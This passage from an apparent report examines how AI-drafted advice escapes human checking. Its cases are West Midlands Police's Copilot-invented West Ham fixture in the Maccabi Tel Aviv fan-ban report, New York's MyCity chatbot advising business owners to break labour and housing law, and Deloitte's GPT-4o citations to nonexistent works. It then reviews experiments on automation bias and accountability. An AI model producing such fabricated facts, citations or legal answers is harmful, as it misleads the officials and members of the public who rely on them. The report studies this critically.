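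Anyone who handled the claim could have checked the fixture in a minute or two, but apparently nobody did. The claim also looked more reliable at each step. It began as a search result in a September email, and by late October it was stated as fact, with a date, in a report. According to the policing inspectorate, the most senior level of the force had approved that report.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that the national football intelligence system held no information about Maccabi playing in Britain. Guildford told the MPs that an officer then turned to Google, and Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, asked why the officer hadn't stopped at the empty result. The officers would have done better to rely on that result, because an empty database search is useful information, while a language model given the same question can easily invent a plausible fixture.

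According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, confidential evidence indicated that some of the force's key claims about disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, and violence around that match was central to the case for a ban. Senior officers repeated the claims to the advisory group and to Parliament.

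### Whether the AI errors caused the ban

The order of events makes it unlikely that the invented match caused the ban.

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the advisory group | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | An oral briefing and a preference for no away fans | Adopted this as a planning assumption |
| 10 October | A letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of the information from an AI search | Had asked the day before for a clearer rationale |
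| 16 October | A second oral briefing, without those inaccuracies | Advised that no away fans should attend |
| 24 October | A written report with the invented match and other errors | Considered the question again and kept its advice |

The group had therefore advised a ban eight days before it received the report with the false match. The police watchdog has since described that report as underpinning the ban, which is accurate only if the decision is dated to the later meeting. Birmingham City Council gives that dating some support in its letter to the MPs, *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2025), where it insists that the group started afresh on 24 October and reached an entirely new assessment. The MPs date the decision to 16 October.

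Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary at the time, writes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the inaccuracies missing from the oral briefing on 16 October would still have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. That may be true of the claims about Amsterdam, but the date of Maccabi's last visit to Britain seems less likely to have made anyone more afraid of its fans. The MPs' report identifies the force's assessment of the Amsterdam disorder as the "tipping point" but does not specify which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, so how much the tool contributed to the ban remains uncertain.

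Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the October report and traced only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. Among the others, the report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. The report also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

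Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which gave too much weight to evidence against the Maccabi fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. But the force had consulted the local Jewish community too late, had spoken to no foreign police except the Dutch about Maccabi's fans, and had kept poor records. An officer took handwritten notes during the crucial call with the Dutch commanders, turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals.

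The invented match got so much attention partly because anyone could disprove it by looking up a fixture list. The call with the Dutch commanders, by contrast, was not recorded, so nobody can now establish exactly what they said.

The oral briefings were also more accurate than the written documents. Cooke was satisfied that the silver commander's first briefing was not materially inaccurate, apart from another attendee's remark about burning flags. The errors appeared after the chair of the advisory group asked for a clearer rationale, and multiplied when the chair asked for a full written report. The chair had wanted material "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The MPs thought the group had instead given the police a chance to strengthen their case until it included false claims. Asking an adviser for more reasons is therefore a poor substitute for asking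 where the existing ones came from, particularly when software can produce more text with little effort.

### A ban that nobody formally decided

After the ban, the organisations involved disagreed about whose decision it was. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, wrote to the MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that accountability rested with the advisory group. The council's witnesses replied that the group only gives advice. Its advice goes to the football club, and if the club ignores it, the council can consider changing the ground's safety certificate. The council never reached that stage, because Maccabi chose not to take any tickets. The council's leader, John Cotton, said there was then no "decision to be taken".

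Everyone involved had an arguable point about their formal role, but the fans were still barred. The MPs concluded that responsibility ultimately rested with the council because it issues the safety certificate, but that the police had been the main driver of the decision. In its *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), Birmingham City Council welcomes the conclusion about the police and accepts that it too has actions to take.

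It is harder to say whether the advisory group should have challenged the police. Richard Brooks, the council director responsible for the group, told the MPs that its members were not competent to reinterpret police evidence, just as they could not investigate the fire service's advice. The MPs accepted that the group's members would not want to second-guess a partner organisation, but pointed out that events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

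Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different kinds of claim. A council officer cannot judge an informant's reliability or how many police a hostile crowd requires, but can read a published Dutch report or ask for the source of a claim about a football fixture. The group's members needed no policing expertise to make these checks, and had particular reason to make them because they were considering an exceptional measure. In the government's response, published in the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), ministers commit to exploring stronger guidance for these groups.

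The council later gave a small example of how to pass on AI output. Birmingham City Council's *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026), a second letter to the MPs, provides automatic transcripts of the group's meetings. It warns that nobody has checked them and that they were "generated by Microsoft Teams, not an officer", and it includes the recordings so that the MPs can check for themselves. If the Copilot email in September had carried a similar note, the silver commander would have known that the fixture needed checking.

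### The chief constable's denials

Guildford twice gave Parliament the wrong explanation. On 1 December 2025 he attributed the West Ham reference to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the MPs, "We do not use AI", and said an officer had found the match through Google. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable beside him, also said the force had not used AI. Guildford gave Cooke's inspectors the same account, but another interviewee told them clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

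Guildford said he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and he wrote to correct his evidence on 12 January. A football officer had also run a Google search, which may explain some of the confusion.

The MPs accepted that he had not intentionally misled them. They had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him or O'Hara about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had five weeks after the first hearing to find out. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

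Someone gave him a note on where the match had come from, and he presented it to Parliament without establishing what it was based on, so his evidence about the report had the same weakness as the report. He also seems to have had no reliable way of knowing whether his staff used AI, and Smith suspects that most universities have the same problem. Even if a force forbids unapproved tools, its chief cannot safely assume that nobody uses them.

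### Who has answered for it

Guildford was the first to face consequences. On 14 January, the day of Cooke's letter, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Asked who had signed off the evidence, she replied that the final decision on the police recommendation had been the chief constable's, Vaz reports in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*. Guildford retired that month, and Local Government Lawyer quotes him blaming a "political and media frenzy". He received £57,800 when he left, according to Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

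The force has also suspended Copilot, according to the Particle.news summary *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. The suspension removes one source of false claims but would not have prevented the error about 5,000 officers.

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, told five people that it was investigating them. The IOPC (2026) describes what each may have done:

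| Person | Possible failing | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford | Did not ensure due diligence over the October report | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who led the compilation of the report | Did not ensure its accuracy; may have misrepresented some information and mishandled sensitive intelligence | Gross misconduct |
| Staff member who researched intelligence | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
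| Senior officer | Oversaw the operation without enough diligence; lacked impartiality in communications | Misconduct |
| Senior officer | Poor oversight of the report; lacked balance about Maccabi supporters | Misconduct |

These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. But the investigation fits Thompson's approach to the problem of many hands, because it covers the person who ran the search, the person who put the result into a report and the person at the top. The staff member has therefore not become a moral crumple zone so far.

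The staff member is the only one of the five accused of misusing AI, both by getting a false answer from Copilot and by leaving it in circulation. Getting the answer may have been an innocent mistake, depending on the force's training and rules for staff. Leaving it in circulation is more serious if the staff member had reason to doubt it, so how much they knew, and when, could matter more than the search.

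The IOPC's remit does not cover the council, which chose to commission its own review from an outside law firm. Neither Cooke nor the MPs made a finding against Microsoft. The people most affected, the Maccabi supporters and Birmingham's Jewish residents, had no part in the advice and could not have claimed to rely on it. They received an apology from the acting chief constable for the damage to relations, and the MPs' report.

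### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City went further than Birmingham by removing the human adviser. In October 2023 it launched a chatbot on its MyCity website that used Microsoft's AI services to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules, without an official reading the answers first.

In March 2024 journalists at The Markup, a technology news site, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. They asked it whether employers could take a cut of workers' tips, whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and whether shops could refuse cash. It got all three wrong. New York law bars employers from taking the tips and landlords from turning tenants away for using vouchers, and it requires most shops to accept cash.

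The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong and defended the chatbot as a pilot that would improve. The website already warned that the chatbot might produce incorrect content, and the city strengthened the warning. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down to save money.

The city offered the service as an official source but included a disclaimer warning people not to treat it as one. The disclaimer shifted the duty to verify answers from the drafter to the business owner, who was least able to do it. A café owner who knew New York's labour law well enough to check an answer confidently would have had little need to ask.

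A café owner who took workers' tips on the chatbot's advice would still owe them the money, since the city's mistake doesn't cancel their rights. The owner might persuade an inspector to waive a fine, but American courts rarely let people hold a government to an official's wrong statement of the law, as Richmond found. The Markup's reporters tested the chatbot's answers but did not identify a business that had acted on one, so the harm is unknown.

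### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Paying for expert advice does not guarantee that anyone has checked it either. Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After Robodebt, the department had good reason to want an independent opinion. It published the report in July 2025.

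Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He also found citations to other works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the problem in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in preparing the report. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

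The department maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, since consultants can reach a sound conclusion by examining a system and still cite the wrong sources for it. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. A minister reading the first version could not have told which conclusions came from Deloitte's own analysis and which were supported only by an invented book.

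Rudge caught the error because he happened to know the supposed author's work. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look up the references, which is tedious but requires no legal training. The department could have checked a sample of 20 in an afternoon. If 10% of a report's references were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false reference about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

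Deloitte's client had a contract and got some of its money back, but the jobseekers whose payments depended on the system under review had no claim on Deloitte.

| | West Midlands Police | MyCity | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | An intelligence manager using Copilot; officers then wrote the report | The chatbot | Deloitte's staff, partly with GPT-4o |
| Who checked | Senior officers approved the report without catching the false match | Nobody, before the user saw the answer | Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication |
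| Who found the error | The press and Dutch police disputed the Amsterdam claims; an interviewee told inspectors about Copilot | Journalists | An academic reader |
| Who bore consequences | The chief constable retired; five people are under investigation; the fans had already missed the match | The city ended the project; the risk of following its advice lay with businesses | Deloitte repaid part of its fee; the department had to reissue the report |

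In all three cases, outsiders exposed the problem after publication or after the advice had taken effect. This suggests that errors that get past internal checks can survive until a reader has both the knowledge to spot them and a reason to look. It does not show that internal checks usually fail, because cases that insiders catch early seldom become public.

### A thin record in universities

Universities give a lot of advice that others rely on. Research offices tell academics whether a study needs ethical review, registries interpret the rules on resits, and compliance teams explain what a visa sponsor must report. Judging by EDUCAUSE's survey, some of this advice probably starts as an AI draft. But there are very few well-documented cases of such a draft misleading someone, and no published case is as detailed as the West Midlands one.

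The nearest example is a ten-year plan for schools and universities that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published in August 2025. Two education professors at Memorial University led the work on it. CBC News found that the plan had at least 15 citations to works that do not exist. One was to a film that a university style guide uses as a made-up example of how to format a reference. Outside academics suspected that AI had generated the false citations, but nobody has publicly shown how they got into the plan.

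Cases may be scarce because university staff check their drafts well, or just as easily because nobody discovers the errors. Suppose a doctoral student asks the research office whether interviewing members of a bereavement support group needs full ethical review. An administrator pastes the question into an AI assistant, tidies the answer and replies that a short self-assessment form will do. Two years later a journal asks for the approval number, and the ethics committee will not approve interviews that have already taken place. The student may lose the data and much of the thesis.

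A student in England or Wales could complain to the OIA about this, because wrong advice on a procedure is not usually a matter of academic judgement. But the research office might reply that the student had described the project badly, and the student would have no reason to suspect that an AI system had drafted the answer. Unless someone has kept the original question and reply, the student will seem to have just failed to get approval, and nobody will record the case as an AI error.

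## Automation bias in people who review AI drafts

Researchers can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting errors in experiments and counting how many get past people, which can't be done with published failures like the West Midlands report. In some experiments people follow wrong suggestions most of the time, and in others the suggestions hardly affect them.

### Four ways to pass a wrong draft

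A reviewer may approve a wrong draft because they trusted it, because they saw no reason to look further, because a number in it shifted their own estimate, or because disagreeing was too much trouble.

| What goes wrong | A lecturer marking essays | An officer ruling on fees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong output | Doubts the drafted 58 but assumes that the tool applied the criteria more carefully | Has read the employer's letter but assumes that the tool took it into account |
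| Missing what the tool did not flag | Overlooks a copied page because the tool gave no warning | Never looks for the letter because the summary doesn't mention it |
| Anchoring on a number | Would have given 72 unaided but gives 66 after seeing a drafted 61 | Puts an absence at 20 months after seeing the tool's figure of 22, when the passport stamps add up to 14 |
| Avoiding the effort or risk of disagreeing | Thinks 62 is right but would have to rewrite the feedback and justify the change | Suspects that the refusal is wrong but would need a supervisor's approval to reverse it |

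Only the reviewers in the last row believe the draft is wrong and pass it anyway. Training them to spot errors would achieve little, but making drafts easier to reject might help. The officer who never looks for the letter sees nothing on the screen to disagree with. An institution can't distinguish these problems by its override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject.

### The flight simulator experiments

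Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate.

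Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors. They followed the wrong instruction in an average of 3.92 of six cases, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

On average, they thought the aid gave notice of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain what they did.

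Even so, the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided students got 83.0 right and the unaided students 71.9. On the other 12, the aided students got 5.6 right and the unaided students about 11.8. A university that looked only at total accuracy would call such a tool a success, although the people whose cases the tool got wrong would be much worse off than before.

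The students were also busy operating a joystick, whereas an admissions officer can stop and read a file. The error rates probably don't apply to office work, but both kinds of error could occur there.

### The Greek marking experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the Greek experiment that Dickinson used in the argument about academic judgement. Each of 1,339 teachers saw one student exercise in their own subject, a checklist that labelled each of five answers correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10. At random, the researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

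The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the generous version, the student had one right and deserved 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the mark the student deserved.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
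|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Generous: 5 instead of 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, county and experience, the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger with the AI label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 of a mark, or about 14%. For generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analysed the two versions together, they found a significant difference between them.

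Teachers left much of the error in place whoever had supposedly made it, and this matters more than the label. When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, the average gap was nearly half the original three-mark error, even though the checklist almost gave them the answer. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring on the suggested mark. But no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how teachers award marks.

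After marking, the teachers rated the source's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. They calculated each share separately, so the two overlap. In their view, teachers see a strict AI marker as competent and leave its mark alone, but distrust a generous one and correct it.

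One weakness of this explanation is that the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although by less in the harsh one, and it is hard to see why a lower rating would lead to more deference. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

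The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they give universities little reason to assume that their keenest AI users will be their best reviewers.

The teachers were responding to a vignette, a short invented scenario, with no real student, no pile of scripts and no experience of the tool's past marks. Lecturers might defer more, because university essays don't come with a checklist of right answers, but they might also take more care with a real student's work. The planted error was large, equivalent to 30 marks on a 100-point scale. The AI marks in the OpRaise study were typically five to eight marks out, and a lecturer would find errors that small much harder to notice.

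### When disagreeing creates work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people, which *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures taken from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, copying errors that language models make. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one.

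The safety report notes that workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but it omits that they also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Making it more work to disagree seems to have discouraged both good and bad objections. In the fee case, avoiding needless checks wouldn't justify missing more errors, because a needless check takes the university a few minutes, while a missed error could cost the applicant thousands of pounds.

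The kind of error affected detection far more than the extra typing did. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. The Dubai refusal is an error of this last kind because every date in the summary is right and the mistake is in how the policy applies to them. Admissions officers know their policy better than these workers knew carbon accounting, but not every reviewer is an expert in the rules behind a draft.

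Beck and colleagues also found that neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row made a difference. Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half the workers had answered the attitude survey.

Taking longer may not help much. In a simple comparison, the time workers spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy, although the more detailed analysis linked longer times to catching more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper that treats automation bias and anchoring as separate effects, reports that research on time pressure also conflicts. It suggests that the influence of time pressure may depend on the task.

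### Public officials and other professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public decisions in two experiments published in 2023 and found none. They asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about school teachers, and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In both experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

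Participants in the second experiment did show what the two researchers call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no difference.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the faults of algorithms. If so, that alertness may fade over time.

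These null results show only that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. A reviewer who accepts bad advice equally from both would produce the same result, and the person affected would be no better off. Skitka instead compared students who had an aid with students who had none, and those with the aid did much worse on the critical events.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in a real institution, and its results are more encouraging. The study covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. Two equally good statistical models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and they gave different scores to 73% of them. For each application, admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission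 by only 0.42 percentage points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

However, only about 4% of those applicants were admitted. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the result rules out heavy deference but is compatible with a score that raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. The officers also had the essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score to guide their attention, not to propose an outcome, so their position differed from that of an officer who receives a finished refusal letter.

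Professionals may be better reviewers than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Of the studies that found it, five used online workers with no stake in the task, while three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that did not find the bias also used experts on realistic tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched from their own identification to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. But the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the experiment didn't test for omission errors.

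Expertise didn't protect the Greek teachers completely, though, and they had a realistic task in their own subject.

### Reviewing the output of language models

Few experiments test officials on drafts written by a language model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is perhaps the closest to the fee case. A court can give a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but a reviewer must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. Reviewers who saw an AI recommendation on each requirement caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted reviewers avoided. The errors they avoided by accepting good recommendations outweighed the mistakes they accepted, and for most requirements the reviewers and the AI did better together than either did alone.

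Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot that explains the rules of American benefit programmes such as Medicaid. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in difficult cases. At the Central Bank of Ireland, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) found mixed results when staff used generative AI to understand documents and analyse data.

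Reviewers can adopt a machine's errors, as participants did in Skitka's simulator, even when its help raises their average accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases both with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, but when a physician had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time.

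Physicians were much more likely to follow the model's advice when it came with a citation, even when the advice was wrong. Those who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Those who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. They seem to have treated the presence of a reference as a sign of quality, whether or not it supported the answer. A reviewer could easily do the same with a compliance draft that cites "section 35".

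### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore AI output that would have improved their decisions. The physicians did so about as readily as they accepted bad advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although the two overlap.

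The same applies to marking. If a tool is usually right, as Chatley's seems to be on code, a lecturer who always overrules it out of professional pride will give students less accurate marks, even if the review looks independent.

Overrides can also be biased. Lee and colleagues discuss research on a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to depart from it to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In child-welfare screening, by contrast, call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The override rate alone would not show which group had corrected errors and which had added them.

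### Whether accountability improves checking

Institutions attach a person's name to each decision partly in the hope that the person will check it more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability has this effect on a simulated flight task. Participants made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

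Professional airline pilots responded differently in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but the pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also looked at whether people saw themselves as accountable in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

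The link between feeling accountable and checking more is a correlation, and a pilot's conscientiousness might explain both. Pilots, who are responsible for passengers' lives, may also take an experimenter's instruction less seriously than students do. Either way, adding a signature box may not make an experienced lecturer read more closely.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the wider psychology research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain why the results differ. They conclude that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. People who know what their audience wants tend to go along with it. A fee officer whose manager counts completed files knows that the manager wants files completed, and the easiest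 way to complete one is to approve the draft.

Accountability can also make people reject good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers relied less on AI recommendations, and became less accurate, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. They apparently worried about seeming to have no judgement of their own. If a university published each lecturer's override rate, lecturers might override the AI more often without marking more accurately.

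There is little evidence on how accountability affects automation bias, although the question is important for public policy. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, finds "surprisingly little research" on it. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a more relevant test, which repeats their Dutch experiment but makes some participants accountable before they decide. The abstract gives the design but no results.

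### What researchers have tried

*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these versions least. In *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

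Judging first therefore protects people's own opinions, good and bad. It suits essay marking better than tasks at which the tool usually outperforms the reviewer. It also uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

**Showing evidence without a verdict.** *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays on people checking facts that an AI system was unsure about. When they saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, along with search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall in cases where it was wrong. No other display did both. For the fee officer, this would mean seeing the policy clause and the page with the employer's letter, provided the tool had found it, but no drafted refusal.

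This seems to conflict with the physicians' experience of citations, but the physicians saw a reference attached to an answer, whereas the fact-checkers had to use the evidence to reach one. A reference may reassure people who have already been given a conclusion. This explanation is only plausible, since the two experiments used different people and tasks.

**Showing uncertainty or alternatives.** *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain predictions from clinicians limited the harm from bad advice but led them to miss more cases of illness. They may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance, much as Skitka's students did. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two best answers still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. Those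 who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time, so a reviewer who spots a bad draft may still fail to correct it.

**Asking for reasons.** Most systems ask for an explanation only when a reviewer disagrees, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this extra work leads people to agree more. Requiring a reason for agreement too would make the effort more equal, but few studies have tested this directly. The closest recent test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), asked people to question an AI's writing plan by examining its assumptions, considering what-if questions, or both. Few of the differences in overreliance between the versions were statistically significant. Reviewers could also treat a required reason as a formality, particularly if they can ask an AI system to write it.

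In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, where people follow an aid's wrong advice, but not omission errors, where they miss something the aid left out. Such training might help a lecturer resist an AI-drafted mark of 58, but it would do less for an officer whose AI-drafted summary omits a letter. The crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

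A simple warning has some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the rest. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong, and people who report noticing errors may not have corrected them. Megalokonomou doubts that a general warning is enough. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the Greek study's researchers are developing training that shows teachers when their own judgement is likely to fail.

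Better evidence on marking may come from two trials the same group has registered. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) compares teachers who see no AI mark (a condition the Greek experiment lacked), an AI mark alone, or a mark with a short explanation. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten scripts, some with an AI assistant set up to be harsh. For office work, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) tests whether human-resources and finance professionals catch more errors in a document when they think an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human colleague helped with it. None of the three registry entries includes results yet.

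## When sign-off is real oversight and when it is a formality

Experiments on automation bias are only a rough guide to how well a university's own staff review AI drafts, because the results depend so much on the task. The university can learn more by asking whether its reviewers are in a position to reject a wrong draft, and then measuring how often they do.

### What a reviewer needs

Sign-off is real oversight if the reviewer could have noticed that the draft was wrong and stopped it. The reviewer has to know the subject, see the material the decision depends on and have time to read it. They also need the authority to refuse the draft without facing any negative consequences. These conditions overlap with the legal standard of meaningful human involvement, but a manager can check them without waiting for a court to interpret that standard.

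One missing condition can make the others useless. A professor can't judge an essay that isn't on the screen, and having the whole file doesn't help an officer who has only a minute to read it. The burden of refusing is easy to overlook because few employers openly punish refusal. In the invented office with a target of one fee ruling a minute, sending a draft back takes 20 minutes, so each refusal puts the officer 20 files behind. The University of Kent post describes a milder case, in which approval takes one click and rejection takes several steps or a written justification.

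| Condition | What an institution can measure | How the measurement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Source material | Which documents the reviewer opened before approving | Opening a document isn't reading it |
| Time | Minutes per file, compared with how long the file takes to read | A file left open over lunch looks like a careful review |
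| Authority to refuse | Override rate, and how often a manager reinstates a rejected draft | A low rate may only mean that the drafts are good |
| No penalty for refusing | Extra minutes a rejection takes, and whether targets allow for them | Staff may fear a penalty that no rule mentions |

The time a reviewer spends on each file can show that the review was a formality, but not that it was real. A lecturer who approves most marks on 2,000-word essays within three minutes each isn't reading the essays properly. An average of 20 minutes shows only that the lecturer had time to read them.

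Recorded reasons are better evidence of real review when they include a detail from the file that isn't in the draft. An officer who writes "the employer's letter on page 31 covers only the first year" has probably opened the file, but anyone can write "I have considered all the evidence" without opening it. A language model can also produce specific reasons, so an institution should compare the reasons with the log of what the reviewer opened.

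### Planting errors

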